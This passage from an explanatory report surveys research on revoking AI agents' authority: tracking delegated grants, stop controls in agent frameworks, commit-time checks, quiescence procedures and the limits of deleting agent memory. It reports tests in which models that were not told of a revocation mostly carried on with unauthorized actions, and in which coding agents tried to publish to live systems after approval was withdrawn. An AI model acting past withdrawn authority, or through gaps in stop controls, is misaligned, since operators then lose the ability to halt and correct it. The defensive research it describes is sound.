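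They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The team then replayed the 500 recorded runs and compared three rules on 1,960 withdrawals:

| Rule | Correct withdrawals | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Cancel the whole branch | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 tested cases where another grant supported it |
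| Cancel only within one organization | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organization's boundary |

VERA's own rule defines the correct answer, so its perfect score is not evidence in its favour. The other two rows show how far common practice can depart from that rule. The 20 repeats of each workflow were nearly identical by design, so the sample is effectively 25 workflows, all set up by the team. But shared components do seem common in practice, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs that the team extracted from public LangGraph applications had a component with more than one parent.

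The rule assumes that any one surviving grant is enough to keep an agent active. If the office required both assistants to authorize a payment, losing either grant should stop the bookkeeping agent, but VERA would leave it active. The rule is also unsuitable when the shared agent is hijacked, because the office should then cancel the agent even if other grants survive.

### What the system has to remember

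A list of who may currently do what is not enough to apply VERA's rule. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, compare two histories in which an agent has scheduled a data export:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Organization to manager agent, manager agent to export agent | The same two, plus organization to export agent |
| Who has authority now | Both agents | Both agents |
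| After the organization withdraws its grant to the manager agent | The export must not run | The export may run |

Before the withdrawal, even a complete table of who can reach whom through delegation is the same in both histories, so the system can give the right answer afterwards only if it has stored the individual grants or equivalent information.

In a chain of N agents that starts at the root, each party grants authority to the next. An earlier party may also grant authority directly to a later agent, skipping those in between. This shortcut doesn't change current permissions, because the later agent already has authority through the chain. But if everyone else withdraws their grants to that agent, it keeps its authority only if the shortcut exists. The system therefore has to record whether each of the N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts is present, even though current permissions are the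 same in every case.

Choi and colleagues calculate how the memory needed for one permission grows with the number of agents:

| Rules for delegation | Growth in memory |
|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw a grant | N |
| Anyone can withdraw their grants, and an agent may have any number of sources | N² |
| The same, but each agent may have only one source | N log N |

With 100 agents and no restrictions, a system needs about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. A database can easily store that, so the result matters mainly for systems that discard the grants, such as one that stores only current permissions or has a language model summarize the history. Choi and colleagues' formula implies that a system that keeps half the necessary information about randomly chosen shortcuts will get at least 11% of questions about them wrong on average. Allowing each agent only one source saves memory,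 but the bookkeeping agent could then not work for both assistants.

The system also needs a rule for reinstatement. If the office restores the assistant's authority a week later, the grants the assistant had made could start working again, or the system could have deleted them when the office withdrew the authority behind them. Choi and colleagues analyse both rules, and memory still grows as N² under either. Deletion seems safer if the office withdrew the authority because it suspected a hijacking, since the attacker may have made some of those grants.

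To test language models, Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases like the two histories above. A model solved a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. Four open-weight models received extracts from the event history, each at most 256 tokens long, and solved 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the request, they solved 15 or 16.

The second result shows only that the models can use an answer when they have one. The first is weak evidence about their reasoning, because the extracts could leave out the grant that mattered. In a related test, GPT-5.6 solved none of the 32 pairs from extracts, because the two extracts in every pair were identical. It solved 30 when given the full history.

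Models did worse when they had to maintain the record themselves. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived, then judged a request after a further revocation. Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 4 solved 61. When they were given an exact record of the grants, which would have fit within the same limit, they solved 94 and 88. In some of Gemma 4's memories, a grant remained but the grant it depended on was missing.

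The test used synthetic cases and only a few models, but an office doesn't need a model for this job. It can keep the grants in an ordinary database and let the policy decision point calculate the answer. In a separate test of enforcement, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when the authorization check was advisory, and all eight went ahead. It attempted eight more when the check was binding, and none went ahead.

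### Actions that outlast a stop command

Even when the office knows exactly whose authority has ended, work they started earlier may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that leaves behind a queued message and a reservation. Suppose the office assistant has reserved a hotel room and queued a message telling a remote booking service to confirm it and charge the office. The office then cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the assistant's token and sees its process exit. These three signals are accurate, but none shows whether the message is still queued, and a worker at the booking service later reads it and makes the charge.

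Similar failures occur inside agent frameworks. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework:

| Control | Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | An action in a parallel branch ran during the pause | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
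| Resume after approval | An action from before the pause ran a second time | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancellation | A running tool's action took effect after the cancellation | All six, in at least one configuration |
| Timeout | An action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The failures often depended on details that an operator would not notice. Three frameworks could cancel a tool cleanly if it was written as a Python coroutine, a function that regularly hands back control, but not if the same tool ran in a separate thread. CrewAI's timeout error appeared only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's framework avoided one problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it could not interrupt.

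Khan describes these as mismatches between what operators expect and what the controls do, because the frameworks never formally guaranteed that they would halt everything. But someone who refuses a refund will reasonably assume that it hasn't already been issued.

An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on LangGraph. Khan chose tasks likely to trigger this fault, and models on τ-bench mostly made changes one at a time, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. There is less evidence from users about cancellation. Khan found two public reports of work that continued after someone cancelled it, and no way to estimate how often this happens.

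Khan's repair is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every action before it takes effect. Once an operator cancels a run, the gate refuses any later request from that run, even if a leftover thread sends it. With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate, and the gate can't recall an action it released just before the cancellation.

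### Requests that have already passed the check

An action in that position has passed its last check but has not yet happened. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found the same gap in Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. The experiment paused a write request just after Kafka had checked its permission, then withdrew that permission. After every server had applied the change, the paused request resumed and still wrote its message.

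With Santos-Grueiro's repair, Kafka blocks new uses of the withdrawn permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before it confirms the revocation. After that confirmation, no more writes of the one kind that the repair covers will follow. NATS, another messaging system, has a related problem because it can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program that has already received one is about to publish something in response.

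A service can also recheck authority when an action takes effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that reads an approval and prepares to release software. The owner then withdraws the approval. Because the software hasn't changed, a version check passes and the release goes ahead without authority. The paper proposes a rule, commit-time authorization, that requires one complete and current justification for the exact action.

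A single justification has to cover the whole action, because facts that are each current can be misleading in combination. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for that version but then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is current. A service that checked separately for a live approval and a current version would accept a change to version 8 that no live approval covers.

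Telling an agent that its authority has been withdrawn helps more with some models than with others. In tests with five models, prompt notices prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. In coding tasks, the first three models tried to publish to a live system after the owner had revoked approval. All twelve such releases went through when there was no check at the point of publication, and none did when there was one. After most of the blocked attempts, the agents published to a test system for which they had separate permission, so the task could continue.

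### Confirming that withdrawn authority can no longer act

Checking one service is not enough when an agent has left work at several. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that a withdrawn root grant can cause no further actions at any service on a declared list. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. For the hotel booking, it works as follows:

1. Close the root. The office's ledger retires the assistant's current grant in a single step. Nobody can now issue, extend or pass on authority under it, but the queued message can still take effect.
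2. Fence each provider. Every service on the list records a point after which it refuses actions based on the retired grant. If the booking service accepted the charge before its fence, it issues a receipt for that charge. If the message arrives later, the service refuses it.
3. Account for work in transit. Every message between services has its own identifier, and the system must match each one sent with a record that a service accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Otherwise the sender could report an empty outbox and the receiver an empty inbox while the message was still on its way.
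4. Report the result. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means that the evidence shows something still open, such as an unread message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns either of the last two into the first.

Some tasks may be authorized by more than one root. If two departments share a booking agent and one closes its root, the agent can continue a task under the other department's authority. But the system has to check that this authority is sufficient and record the switch, and the task must stay the same. Without these steps, the agent could finish the first department's work using authority that has ended. If the task needed both departments' approval from the start, it has to stop.

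Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases. Seven of these examined an action that a worker process had scheduled before the office tried to stop it:

| What the office did | Late actions |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 of 2 accepted |
| Closed the root without a fence | 1 of 1 accepted |
| Closed the root and installed a fence | 2 of 2 refused |
| The same, followed by a restart or an attempt from an out-of-date process | 2 of 2 refused |

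All 17 test cases gave the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. They chose the cases and expected results themselves and ran the tests on a local ledger with no real providers. The tests show that the fence is what stops a late action, but they don't show whether existing services could supply the fences and records the procedure needs.

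The proof that a "quiescent" report is never false depends on nine assumptions. The most demanding are that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that each piece of work records whose authority it used. Providers must also report truthfully, and their records must survive crashes. Two further assumptions, in effect that providers eventually respond and that outstanding work eventually ends, are needed only to guarantee that the procedure finishes.

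A complete list is plausible for an agent with a few fixed tools, but much less so for one with a command line and open internet access, which could leave work at a service that nobody thought to include.

If a listed service offers no fence and no way to inspect its pending work, the report has to remain indeterminate, because an outside observer couldn't tell a service with nothing pending from one about to make a delayed charge. An indeterminate report may be the usual result at present, because cancellation in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, is a request to stop and doesn't guarantee that the work has ended.

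### What revocation cannot undo

A "quiescent" report can be correct even though the money has gone. If the bank accepted a payment before its fence took effect, the payment stands, and the receipt only records it. Recovering the money is a new action that needs its own permission, which the office shouldn't give to the agent whose authority it has just revoked.

Data that an agent has already read is harder to take back. Withdrawing the assistant's access to customer records stops it from reopening them, but the contents may remain in its conversation, a cache or its long-term memory. Commit-time authorization and root-scoped quiescence both explicitly exclude information that an agent has already obtained.

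Deleting the original record from the agent's memory may not remove the information either. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, most methods of forgetting only make old records less likely to come up, so the right query can still retrieve them. Other systems let a user delete a memory but keep any summaries made from it and its embeddings, which are lists of numbers used to search for related text. For example, an assistant's note that a customer often pays late can remain after every invoice it was based on has been deleted.

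*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that share a memory between several users, found that agents with retrieval systems or external memory could still reveal deleted information. Putting the whole history into the model's context gave the best balance of usefulness, access control and forgetting, but required much more computation.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a system that deletes withdrawn data properly has to find everything derived from it, mark those items as invalid, remove cached copies and rebuild the memory from sources that the agent may still use. This is possible for the note about late payment only if the harness recorded which invoices the assistant used to write it. Developers also need to test deletion separately from task success, because an agent can complete its task while a deleted fact still influences the answer.

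This works only for copies that the office controls. If the assistant has sent the customer records to an outside analysis service, the office can ask the service to delete them but usually cannot check that every copy is gone.
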